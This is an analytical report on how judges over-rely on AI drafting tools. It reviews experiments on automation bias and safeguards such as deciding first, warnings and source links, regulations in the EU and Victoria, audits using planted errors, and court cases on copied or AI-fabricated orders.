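The pilot produced a little evidence about catching errors. The project team put ten test questions to the citation assistant, which handled nine perfectly and invented an author's first name in the tenth. Yet 91% of the judges' ratings of that assistant were positive. The Superior Court of Québec suggests that users valued its general reliability and "may not notice edge cases". A judge who misses an invented first name has not checked the citation against the source, although the error itself will rarely harm a litigant.

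Across all sessions and tests, the project team recorded fewer than ten cases in which an assistant invented something, and the court calls the problem marginal. But the team could record only the cases that somebody noticed. Its own tests found one invention in 90 questions. At that rate, one question in each of the 893 sessions would have produced about ten inventions, so the recorded number doesn't suggest that many went unnoticed. However, a rate based on a single error is far too uncertain to rule that out.

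### What judges can report about their own reliance

The court bases its conclusions about independence on judges' own reports. In the final survey, 84% agreed that the assistants had been useful without undermining their professional autonomy or judgment, which the court finds reassuring. Its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), adds that no judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, and concludes that courts can use such tools without compromising judges' independence, provided they follow strict rules.

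Judges can report fairly reliably how often they used a tool, whether it annoyed them, which of its mistakes they noticed, and whether they felt pressure to accept its suggestions. Some participants said they were worried about relying too heavily on the assistants and checking them less carefully. This is compatible with the reassuring answers, since a judge may feel independent now and still doubt that she will stay vigilant.

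But a judge cannot report influence she did not notice. If an assistant's wording made a finding firmer, or its list of provisions led her to overlook one that wasn't on it, she would probably remember the decision as entirely her own. Participants in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment often described their reliance on the advice inaccurately, even though they had made an estimate before seeing it.

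Silence is therefore weak evidence. Suppose AI influenced three of the 19 judges in some decision, and each had a 10% chance of noticing it and saying so. The probability that none of them would report it is:

0.9³ ≈ 0.73

Someone who initially thought this much influence was as likely as none should still consider it 42% likely (0.73 ÷ 1.73) after hearing that nobody reported any. The survey would be stronger evidence against it if judges usually noticed such influence, but research on automation bias and anchoring gives little reason to expect that they do.

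A judge who noticed that a language model had affected a ruling would also find it awkward to report this. The court's framework forbids AI to compromise judicial independence, and the court was running the survey. The participating judges had also volunteered, so they were probably more open to technology than their colleagues, as the court acknowledges.

The answers about autonomy may partly reflect how judges felt about the project. All seven judges with uninterrupted access agreed that the tools had preserved their autonomy, as did five of the six who started late. Of the six who lost access early, four agreed, and only one called the experience positive. Losing access a few weeks earlier could easily have made these judges less generous in the survey, but it should not have made the same assistants a greater threat to their independence. With such small groups, the difference could also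 be due to chance.

It would have helped to check these answers against what judges asked the assistants, as Mehmood and colleagues could do with JudgeGPT's logs, but the Québec court had deliberately ruled this out. Only the judge could see her own conversations, so that neither court administrators nor the justice ministry could monitor her. This protects judges' independence from the government well, but it makes a loss of independence to the software harder to detect.

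The court recommends tracking usage and satisfaction over a longer period, partly to detect over-reliance and reduced vigilance. Usage may help somewhat, but satisfaction is a poor measure of either problem, because a judge who stops checking the assistant's answers will probably be more satisfied with it.

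## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance?

Several safeguards reduce over-reliance in experiments, but none eliminates it. Warnings are the easiest to require but have some of the weakest results. Nearly all the experiments used members of the public, which may exaggerate the problem. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Experts aren't immune, as the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions show. But a safeguard could work better or worse for a judge than for a paid volunteer.

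### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A decide-first rule is meant to give the judge her own conclusion to compare with the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this idea. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants, one accused of homicide, one of making threats and one of trespassing. For each defendant, they read seven witness statements that either all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence, though two did so less clearly. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

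Half the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment with the rating no longer on the screen. The others gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. Everyone could choose high, medium or low. The table shows the results for the case where the AI was wrong.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, rating not on screen: correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
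| Response to the AI's rating: correct | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Response to the AI's rating: medium | 43.2% | 46.1% |
| Response to the AI's rating: same as the AI | 13.5% | 19.7% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right 66% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 43% after they saw it. People who saw the rating first were right 34% of the time, and the remaining nine-point difference between the groups could be due to chance. If the first group's initial answers show how accurate people are without the AI, over-reliance lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points when the rating came first and by 23 when it came second.

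Few people adopted the wrong rating outright. More than 40% of each group settled on "medium", halfway between the AI's rating and the witness statements. A judge who must grant or deny an injunction has no halfway answer, but she could compromise similarly in her reasons, for example by weakening a finding she had been right to state firmly.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants and nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous statements, so the right answer was obvious, and asked participants to rate the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged first gave an average of 18, and people who had already seen the AI's wrong rating gave 28. When the statements pointed to guilt, those who judged first averaged 80, and those who had seen the wrong rating averaged 71. A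 wrong rating therefore moved people by about ten points even when all the evidence contradicted it.

Judging first again made little difference to how people responded to the AI. In the three cases with a wrong rating, 31.3% of those who judged first gave three correct responses, compared with 29.5% of the others. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the wrong rating again cancelled the benefit of judging first. Their evidence is weaker than in the first experiment because people gave their own judgments on the 100-point scale but responded to the AI on the three-point one.

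An experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, had more encouraging results. Participants estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise it, were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first and those who never saw it.

Neither study shows whether a judge who recorded her view first would keep it after reading a persuasive draft. The AI in the Spanish experiments gave a rating with no reasons, and people still moved towards it. Ten pages of argument could move a judge further. But she would have more reasons for her own view than someone who has just read seven short statements, especially if she has studied the briefs and written down why the state should win. No published experiment seems to have tested judges in this position. A written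 record would at least let her notice that she had changed her mind, and ask whether the draft contained an argument she had missed or was merely well written.

Judges such as Rodriguez, who say they decide the case before asking for a draft, give up much of the time that AI could save. Suppose a judge needs five hours to read the file and decide, three to write the order, and one to check an AI draft. Deciding first and then using the draft takes six hours instead of eight, while only checking the draft takes one. If a rule required judges to decide first, a judge with a full docket would be tempted to skim the file and record a hasty view before turning to the draft. She would comply with the rule but have little to compare the draft with.

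### Warning the judge about the tool

In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing if the score was not the only factor that determined the sentence and judges received written warnings about the algorithm's shortcomings (EPIC, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks*, 2016). Danielle Citron, a law professor, called the court's faith in these secret techniques "unwarranted", because people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction.

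Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The participants made bail decisions in real past cases, and the researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the warnings changed people's estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates. The warnings did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

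Rewriting the warnings in plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were. The warnings also did not change bail decisions when people saw the prediction without deciding first. One possible reason is that people had to choose between detaining and releasing the defendant, so a warning could lower their estimate of the risk without changing their decision. For example, someone who would detain anyone above 50% would still detain a defendant if a warning lowered her estimate from 60% to 55%.

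Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested a stronger version that combined striking graphical warnings with feedback and a reward for being right, and it made decisions worse. People followed the machine's advice less, but mainly when it was closer to the truth, so the warnings mostly reduced appropriate reliance.

A general warning encourages a judge to distrust the tool without helping her decide which drafts to reject. If 10% of AI drafts are faulty and a warning leads her to reject one draft in ten at random, she will reject about nine sound drafts for every faulty one. A warning that the tool often misses jurisdictional defences would help her more, because she would know what to check. Someone would have to test the tool to write such a warning, and update it as the vendor changed the model.

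The wording of a warning may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that warnings could reduce the influence of a biased AI on people's decisions. In one experiment, they gave people the AI's error rate as either its accuracy or its risk of error, and emphasising the risk worked better. A vendor that advertises a tool as 97% accurate could also say that it gets three answers in every hundred wrong. But the Wisconsin warnings were tested on decisions much closer to a judge's work, so they are the better guide to what a court can expect from a standard notice.

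### Making the reader stop and think

Designers have also tried to reduce over-reliance with cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can go on, for instance by asking for their own answer first or delaying the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several of these features with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

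When the AI was wrong, people who simply saw its suggestion and explanation followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people given a forcing function, which required them to reflect. The forcing function also raised the rate of finding the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people who worked without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions. If over-reliance is measured as the accuracy gap from that unaided group, the forcing function roughly halved it, from 41 percentage points to 22.

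Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with forced reflection and without it (57% and 56%). They also found the designs that forced reflection more complex. People who trusted the AI more and wanted to use it frequently tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a court might choose badly if it picked a drafting tool by asking judges which one they liked best.

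Later studies have been less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thought. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who stop heeding warnings when they see too many. Similarly, a judge who must answer "Have you considered the opposing argument?" 30 times a week will probably start answering "Yes" without thinking.

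The experiment closest to reviewing an AI draft is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). It gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans, such as a missing or irrelevant step, and carried it into the draft. Some participants then had to identify what the plan assumed, others had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third group did both, and a control group had no prompt.

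In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, people who answered the assumptions prompt were significantly less likely to accept a faulty draft than those who answered the "what if" prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but people with no prompt fell between the two groups and did not differ reliably from either. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, even linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. The study therefore gives courts little reason to think that adding such a question to a drafting tool would help judges find errors.

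Its interviews with 12 other people are more suggestive. Seven of them did not look at the source material until the AI had shown them its plan and draft. The prompts often led people back to material they had skimmed or ignored. If a prompt sent a judge back to the state's brief, that might help her more than any answer she typed into the box. A court could try asking her to cite the page of the brief with the losing side's best argument, which she can't easily do without opening it.

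### Explanations and links to sources

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which an AI's explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected mistakes in short texts. Partial explanations reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced it more. Few explanations in a judgment are as easy to test as a marked path, where anyone can add up the lengths.

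*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations that are harder to check. In the experiment, 308 Americans received difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with a language model's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both. The table shows how often people agreed with the model.

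| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources without explanations made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But when a wrong answer came with both, people accepted it almost as often as when it came with neither. An AI draft with linked citations always combines the two, since most of its text explains why one side should win. These results suggest that a judge might review better if the tool gave her the relevant passages and left the argument to her.

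Sources can help only if people open them, and in this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, people who clicked got only 37% of answers right, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. People who had links but did not click got 24% right. Some of that difference may be because careful people click more. People also took longer with sources, averaging 1.39 minutes per question instead of 0.89 when the model gave a wrong answer and no explanation.

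Judges would probably do better than these participants, because they know the subject, have a duty to check, and work with a tool that is right far more than half the time. What the links point to also matters. The Los Angeles assistant linked each recommendation to the page that settled a narrow question, so a student could check it in seconds. A link to a 40-page precedent also provides a source, but it leaves most of the checking to the judge.

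People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, agreeing with them 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. One inconsistent explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by figures that put the share at about half. Better models contradict themselves less often, so judges will have fewer such clues to the errors that remain.

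### Accountability and training

Holding people accountable for their decisions seems to reduce over-reliance, at least when they have to answer for accuracy. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students whom they held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task and the design of the tool.

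Judges already sign their orders, give reasons and face appeals, so a court that wants more accountability has to decide what to add. If it counts the cases a judge resolves each month, it holds her accountable for speed, which could make her check less. If it gives her feedback on errors that colleagues found in her orders, it holds her accountable for accuracy, but the feedback would leave out errors that nobody noticed. It may also help only a little. Before Engel and Grgić-Hlača added graphical warnings, giving people feedback and rewarding them for correct answers had only a small effect, and the statistical evidence for it was weak.

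There is even less direct evidence for training. In Pakistan, targeted training shifted judges towards safer uses of JudgeGPT, but nobody measured whether it helped them catch the tool's errors. The content and order of the training may matter. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites a study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Vendors' demonstrations usually begin with what the tool does well, but a court could begin its training with a persuasive draft that omits the winning argument, and let judges discover the omission. This might also make some judges reject good drafts, so a test of such training should include both sound and faulty drafts.

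### Opposing drafts and AI as a critic

A court could also have the tool write one draft for each side. The judge would no longer start from a single outcome, and she would have a draft to work from whichever side she favored. Some research on anchoring supports this. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer reported that car experts valuing a used car were less influenced by a suggested price after they had thought of reasons why it might be wrong. Each draft would give the judge reasons to doubt the other, though reading them may help her less than having to think of them herself.

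No published experiment seems to have given judges opposing drafts. Reviewing two drafts would take longer, since they contain twice as many citations to check. Both drafts may also share a fault. If the tool's search missed the controlling precedent, neither draft will cite it, and the judge could be reassured by how thorough they look and think she has seen everything. The procedure might also make a one-sided case look close, because a language model can write a plausible order in favor of a party with no valid argument.

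A judge can write her own decision and have the AI check it for mistakes, rather than reviewing a draft the AI wrote. Agudo and colleagues recommend something similar, with a human auditor or committee to resolve disagreements between the judge and the AI. They did not test the proposal, but their results show why the auditor matters. Some participants gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's opinion, and a wrong opinion led many of them to abandon a correct answer. A judge could likewise abandon a sound ruling after receiving a mistaken criticism of it.

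*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. Its method, the hybrid confirmation tree, accepts any answer on which a person and the AI agree and asks another person to settle the rest. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that judges are right in 80% of cases and the AI in 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 72% of cases, both are wrong in 2%, and they disagree in 26%. If a second judge settles the disagreements and gets 80% of them right, total accuracy is:

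0.72 + 0.26 × 0.80 = 0.928

In that example, this safeguard leaves errors in 7.2% of cases, compared with 11.7% when judges saw the AI's advice. But a second judge must decide about a quarter of all cases, and courts turn to AI because they are short of judges. The gain will also be smaller if judges and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong, because more of their matching answers will then be wrong. Some litigants would also lose a favourable ruling because the AI's answer was different, which many courts would find hard to defend.

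A more limited critic would avoid much of this. It could flag a quotation in paragraph 12 of the judge's order that is not in the statute, or the order's failure to mention the state's argument about the plaintiffs' right to sue. She can check either point quickly without deferring to the tool's view of the outcome. But she would lose the time a drafting tool saves, and checking false alarms would take even more time. No published trial seems to have measured whether such criticism leads judges to correct more errors than it introduces.

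### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, so it probably covers a tool built to draft rulings. The version adopted in 2024 applies Article 14 to these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this until December 2027 at the latest, so the date may have changed.

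Awareness is a modest goal, given the evidence on warnings. Participants in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment changed their estimates, which shows that they became aware of the machine's limits, but they made the same bail decisions. Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors, so a provider might claim to comply by showing a notice at the start of each session. However, the broader demand for effective oversight could be read to require more.

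Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few. Providers must make awareness possible, but automation bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence, but doesn't require it to address the bias. A vendor can put links beside every citation, but it can't give a judge fewer cases or an extra hour to read the file. During the drafting of the Act, the European Parliament called for safety by design, training and meaningful oversight to overcome automation bias, and referred to experiments on the subject. The explanatory text of the final Act left this out. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on the bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself as a risk.

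The Australian state of Victoria instead restricts what judges may use AI for. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* recommended prohibiting AI for judicial decision-making while allowing supportive uses. The Supreme Court of Victoria adopted similar guidelines on 14 May 2026. Its announcement quoted Chief Justice Richard Niall, who said that AI would be "an aid to, not a replacement of, judicial decision-making" (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2026). Under the guidelines, judges "must not use GenAI for judicial decision-making", but they may use AI to organise and find case materials, produce summaries and chronologies, help with legal research, and proofread. For work on cases, they may use only court-approved tools.

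The guidelines do not specify whether drafting reasons counts as decision-making. They leave drafting off the list of supportive uses and describe giving reasons as part of deciding a case, so the safer reading is that judges should not ask AI to write their reasons. But a judge who has already reached her decision could argue that a tool that writes it up is only supporting her. Quebec's chief judges removed this ambiguity by explicitly advising against AI-written reasons.

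Victoria's guidelines deal better with help from staff. They advise judges to give the people who assist them clear directions about using AI and how much of that use to disclose. A judge who does this is less likely to review an AI draft believing that her clerk wrote it. The guidelines also state that AI summaries are no substitute for reading or listening to the evidence when a decision calls for it. This principle is sound, but the guidelines don't require a judge to read the evidence before the summary. If she reads the summary first, she may go through the evidence looking for what it led her to expect. The guidelines also don't require her to record a provisional view, and they include no test of whether a judge who relies on AI research finds the cases it missed. The court intends to review the guidelines as the technology and its own experience change.

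## How to tell real review from a formality

A court that adopts safeguards still has to find out whether its judges are reviewing AI drafts or only signing them. A signed order looks much the same either way, so the court can get better evidence by asking a judge what she knows about the case that was not in the draft, and by testing whether she notices mistakes.

### Signs that the judge made the decision

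A judge who has made up her own mind can explain her ruling without looking at the draft. Suppose a colleague asks the judge in the state-law case, the day after she signs, why the state lost. If she read the draft attentively, she will answer well, but she may only be repeating it. A better test is to ask about something the draft left out, such as the state's best argument or the declaration that troubled her most. She will probably have an answer if she worked from the file, but she may say the case was straightforward if she worked from the draft.

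The conversation with the judge has to happen soon after her review, because with a hundred other cases she will forget the details of this one. She may also misremember how she checked the draft, as the pilots did when they remembered signals that never appeared, so her account is weak evidence. A note she wrote before opening the draft is better evidence.

The judge should also be able to notice a material error, meaning one that could change the outcome or a reason the outcome depends on. A single case can't show whether she can, because signing a sound draft is right whether or not she read it. A court can learn how often she catches such errors only from a series of drafts whose errors someone else knows.

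Finally, the judge must have been able to reach a different result without an unreasonable amount of extra work. Otherwise, she may have signed the draft only because rewriting it would have taken too long. A court could check its own records for signs of this. Suppose it assigns cases by rotation, so that the drafts judges receive in busy weeks are about as good as those in quiet weeks. If judges reverse the proposed outcome in 6% of drafts in quiet weeks and 2% in busy ones, workload is affecting some outcomes. The court would need about 370 drafts from each kind of week for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and it still wouldn't know which rate was closer to the right one.

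### Why the share of unchanged drafts misleads

Courts can easily count how often judges sign drafts unchanged, but a high figure doesn't prove rubber-stamping, and similar figures can hide large differences in how well judges catch errors. Suppose two judges each receive 200 AI drafts, of which 10 contain a material error, and change only the drafts in which they find one. Judge A catches eight errors and signs 96% of her drafts unchanged, while Judge B catches three and signs 98.5% unchanged. An administrator comparing those percentages would probably conclude that the judges work in much the same way, although Judge B misses seven errors and Judge A only two.

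The figures are close because errors are rare:

share signed unchanged = 1 − (error rate × catch rate) − share changed for other reasons

If 5% of drafts contain errors, a judge who corrects every error and changes nothing else signs 95% of drafts unchanged, while a judge who never opens a draft signs 100%. When judges correct only errors, the share of drafts they sign unchanged can therefore differ by at most five percentage points, however much their diligence varies, and by at most one point if a better tool cuts the error rate to 1%.

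Changes made for reasons other than correcting errors can even reverse the ranking. Judge C rewrites sentences in 59 sound drafts to improve the prose, and catches one error. She signs only 70% of her drafts unchanged, so she looks like the most independent of the three judges. If a court told its judges to change at least a tenth of their drafts, more of them would edit the way she does.

| | Errors caught, of 10 | Signed unchanged | Catch rate | 95% interval for the catch rate |
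|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 96% | 80% | 49–94% |
| Judge B | 3 | 98.5% | 30% | 11–60% |
| Judge C | 1 | 70% | 10% | 2–40% |

The last column gives the range of true catch rates that fit each count reasonably well. The ranges for Judges A and B overlap, so luck may explain part of the gap between them, and it would be unfair to discipline Judge B on this evidence. With 50 errors per judge and each judge's catch rate unchanged, the ranges would be 67–89% for Judge A and 19–44% for Judge B, and they would not overlap.

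If one draft in 20 contains an error, a judge would have to review 1,000 drafts to see 50 errors. Someone would also have to check all 1,000 against their files to find the errors, as law students did for default judgments in Los Angeles. Planting errors in the drafts avoids most of that work, because the auditor already knows what is wrong and where.

### Planting errors in live cases or simulated ones

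The most realistic audit would plant errors in the drafts of live cases without telling the judge which drafts contained them. This would measure how carefully she reads in her ordinary work, when nobody seems to be watching. But it would also put false statements about real people in front of the judge deciding their case.

If the judge missed the planted error, someone would have to intercept the order before it took effect. That might work for written orders that can wait a day, but not for rulings she announces from the bench. Even catching the error might not undo the harm. The frivolous $75,000 motion seems to have lowered awards even though judges rejected it, so a planted figure could lower a real award even after the judge had spotted it and struck it out.

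Planting errors also raises a problem of independence. Whoever plants the error communicates secretly with a judge about a pending case, and neither party can respond. If a justice ministry ran the audit, it would feed false information to judges who may be hearing cases against the government. A court could run the audit itself, with its judges' consent, but the litigants would not have consented. A losing party who found out would have a good reason to ask for a new hearing.

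An auditor could plant only harmless errors, such as a wrong page number. This would meet most of the objections, but it would measure very little, since a judge who checks page numbers may still overlook a missing argument.

Simulated files are therefore the better choice, at least for contested cases. A court could take closed cases, change the names, and have a tool draft rulings, some of them with planted errors. Some judges should decide the same files without a draft, to separate over-reliance from ordinary mistakes. The set should also include plenty of sound drafts.

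Judges who know they are being tested with planted errors will read more carefully than usual. They will also be more alert if half the files contain an error than if one in 20 does, but making errors as rare as they are in practice would make the test far too long. A court should therefore treat the result as a best case. If judges catch 60% of planted errors when they are looking for them, they probably catch fewer on a normal day. Limiting judges to the time they normally spend on such cases would make the test somewhat more realistic.

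The court can spread the faulty drafts across many judges instead of giving 50 to each. If 50 judges each reviewed four files, two of them containing a planted error, the court would have 100 planted errors. If the judges caught 60, the 95% interval for the group's detection rate would be about 50–69%, or somewhat wider if some judges are much better than others. With only two errors per judge, the court could not rank individuals, which might make judges more willing to take part. It could compare kinds of error, but if it split the 100 into 50 invented citations and 50 omitted arguments, each estimate would be less precise.

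### Decisions copied from a party's draft

Judges signed documents written by other people long before AI. In many American state courts, judges ask the winning side's lawyer to draft the order, and appeals courts have had to decide whether the result was still the judge's decision. To do so, appeals courts have looked for signs in the record that the judge reviewed the draft, but they have seldom tried to measure that review.

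In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Anderson v. City of Bessemer* (1985), a woman had applied to run a city's recreation programmes and lost out to a less experienced man. After a trial, the judge issued a short memorandum finding that the city had discriminated against her, and asked her lawyer to expand it into full findings. The city objected at length to the lawyer's draft, and the judge's final findings differed considerably from it. The justices saw no reason to doubt that the conclusions were his own. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of such rulings, quotes their warning that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate, but also their view that even findings adopted word for word "are those of the court" and stand unless clearly wrong.

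A Pennsylvania judge fared worse in *Bright v. Westmoreland* (2004), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. A man on probation had murdered John Bright's daughter, and Bright sued the county and others. The defendants' lawyers wrote a proposed opinion dismissing the case, and the judge issued it nearly verbatim. His only substantive changes were to strike one sentence and add a section dismissing the claims against the murderer. He kept a section rejecting some of Bright's claims on a ground the defendants had never raised in their motions.

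The appeals court found nothing in the record to show independent review. By Bright's account, which nobody rebutted, the judge announced before Bright had filed his response that he would dismiss the case, and Bright never got a chance to object to the proposed opinion. The appeals court also distinguished findings of fact, which a party may help to draft, from opinions, which it called "the core work-product of judges". It reversed the dismissal and ordered a fresh review.

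The judges in *Anderson* and *Bright* had both decided before the lawyers drafted anything. This counted as proof of independent thought in *Anderson*, where the judge had already heard the trial, but it counted against the judge in *Bright*, who had heard only one side. A court that requires judges to decide before they use an AI draft should therefore make sure they have read both sides' arguments before they record a conclusion.

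The most forgiving ruling is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). After a 30-day trial over a baby's brain damage, the judge held a hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable for $4 million. He had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment from the plaintiffs' closing submissions without saying so. British Columbia's appeals court ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court disagreed, because courts presume that a judge has done his job. To overcome that presumption, a party must show that a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues.

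The justices found signs that he had. He had written some paragraphs himself, stated his final conclusions in his own words and rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments. Bennett Jones' *SCC Greenlights Judicial Borrowing* (2013) adds that they gave him credit for editing the copied passages and dismissed a wrong date he had copied as a technical error.

Yet when the same justices turned to the substance, they overturned the findings against four of the five defendants. For example, the judge had held the nurse and the hospital liable for reacting too slowly, although the evidence showed that nobody could have delivered the baby in time to prevent the damage. He had thought about the case enough to satisfy the test but still got most of it wrong. Nobody knows whether writing all the reasons himself would have helped, but the justices did observe that putting reasons into one's own words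 helps a judge work through the issues. BC Injury Law's *The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying* quotes the passage, which recommends that judges do this in complex cases and accepts that they may adopt a party's draft in clear ones.

Editing is a particularly weak sign of real review. In *Andre v. Bendix*, a 1985 case that LLRX quotes, a judge adopted 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief, including typographical errors. The winning side counted 94 places where he had changed the text, mostly deletions. The appeals court accepted this as proof that he had read the brief, but still considered the findings inadequate. The judge's decision cited numbered "Facts" that were missing from it because they were in a separate document he had not adopted.

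A recent murder case is a similar example involving AI. In the Georgia Supreme Court's *Payne v. State* (2026), a prosecutor had used AI to draft an order denying a new trial to Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence. Law & Crime reports that the prosecutor's draft was 37 pages long and the judge's signed order was 33, so somebody had probably cut it, but nine citations in the signed order were to cases that do not exist or do not support the point. The justices sent the case back for a new order without such citations and urged trial judges to assume that AI may have helped write any proposed order, according to *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026). The new order could deny Payne's request again for the same reasons, citing real cases.

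Georgia courts had issued such an order before. In 2025 the state's Court of Appeals vacated a divorce ruling that relied on two fictitious cases, The Volokh Conspiracy reported. In June 2026 the court called a third order "regrettable", according to *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026).

### What carries over to AI drafts

Appeals courts could judge these copied decisions because they could compare them with the source. In *Bright*, the copying was raised only in a single footnote, and the proposed opinion was not in the court file, so the appeals judges had to ask the defendants' lawyers for it. When a judge uses an AI tool, the draft usually stays in chambers, and the parties may not know it exists. A court could keep every AI draft for later audit, but judges would reasonably worry about who might read them. Québec's Superior Court hid judges' conversations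 with its assistants from administrators for that reason.

Some signs of independent judgment would also be weaker evidence of real review when AI wrote the draft. LLRX lists signs that courts and scholars have suggested, including an oral ruling before anyone drafts, citations to the evidence and the law, and the removal of partisan language. A language model supplies citations and a neutral tone without any thought from the judge. In *Cojocaru*, it mattered a good deal that the judge made some findings against the party whose text the judge copied, but an AI draft can't provide similar evidence because the tool represents neither side.

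An early ruling is still evidence of real review, provided the judge also explains it. In a 1983 case from the same collection, Maine's top court vacated a judgment because the trial judge had asked the winning lawyer for findings without indicating why that side had won, and the evidence was too complex for the lawyer to guess the reasons. A judge who tells an AI tool only to deny the request creates the same problem, except that the tool will produce a confident-sounding guess at her reasons, and she may find it convincing.

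The losing side's chance to object also still matters, as it did in *Anderson*. Ehrlich proposes showing lawyers an AI-drafted tentative opinion, which would let them object before the judge signs.

### Errors that gave a decision away

Most known failures came to light because an AI tool fabricated something. In the Mississippi case, the draft skipped a review that normally has several levels and includes a cite-checking tool, as Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he still signed the ruling, as Judge Neals did in the New Jersey case. If both accounts are right, a judge's signature does not even show that his chambers had finished checking the text.

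Wingate had earlier called the mistakes clerical, meaning that someone had failed to confirm certain information but the core legal reasoning and the result were sound. It is hard to separate clerical mistakes from legal reasoning in an order that relied on declarations from people who do not appear in the record, because a judge cannot weigh missing evidence.

His chambers now require a second law clerk to review each draft independently, and they attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final version. The printouts should reveal an invented precedent, such as the one that survived in the corrected order, but would not have revealed the invented plaintiffs, statutory phrases or declarations. The second clerk may help catch those, although pairs of students in Skitka's experiment caught no more errors than students working alone.

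Neals's order came from a securities lawsuit. According to Fox News, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, although the judge's chambers already prohibited it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that Neals has since put the ban in writing and added several levels of review. The review is probably the more useful measure, because the earlier ban didn't stop the intern.

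Litigants found the errors in both cases, but only after the orders were public. They are less likely to notice an omitted argument, and a steady appeal rate, like the one in Pakistan, would not reveal the omission either.

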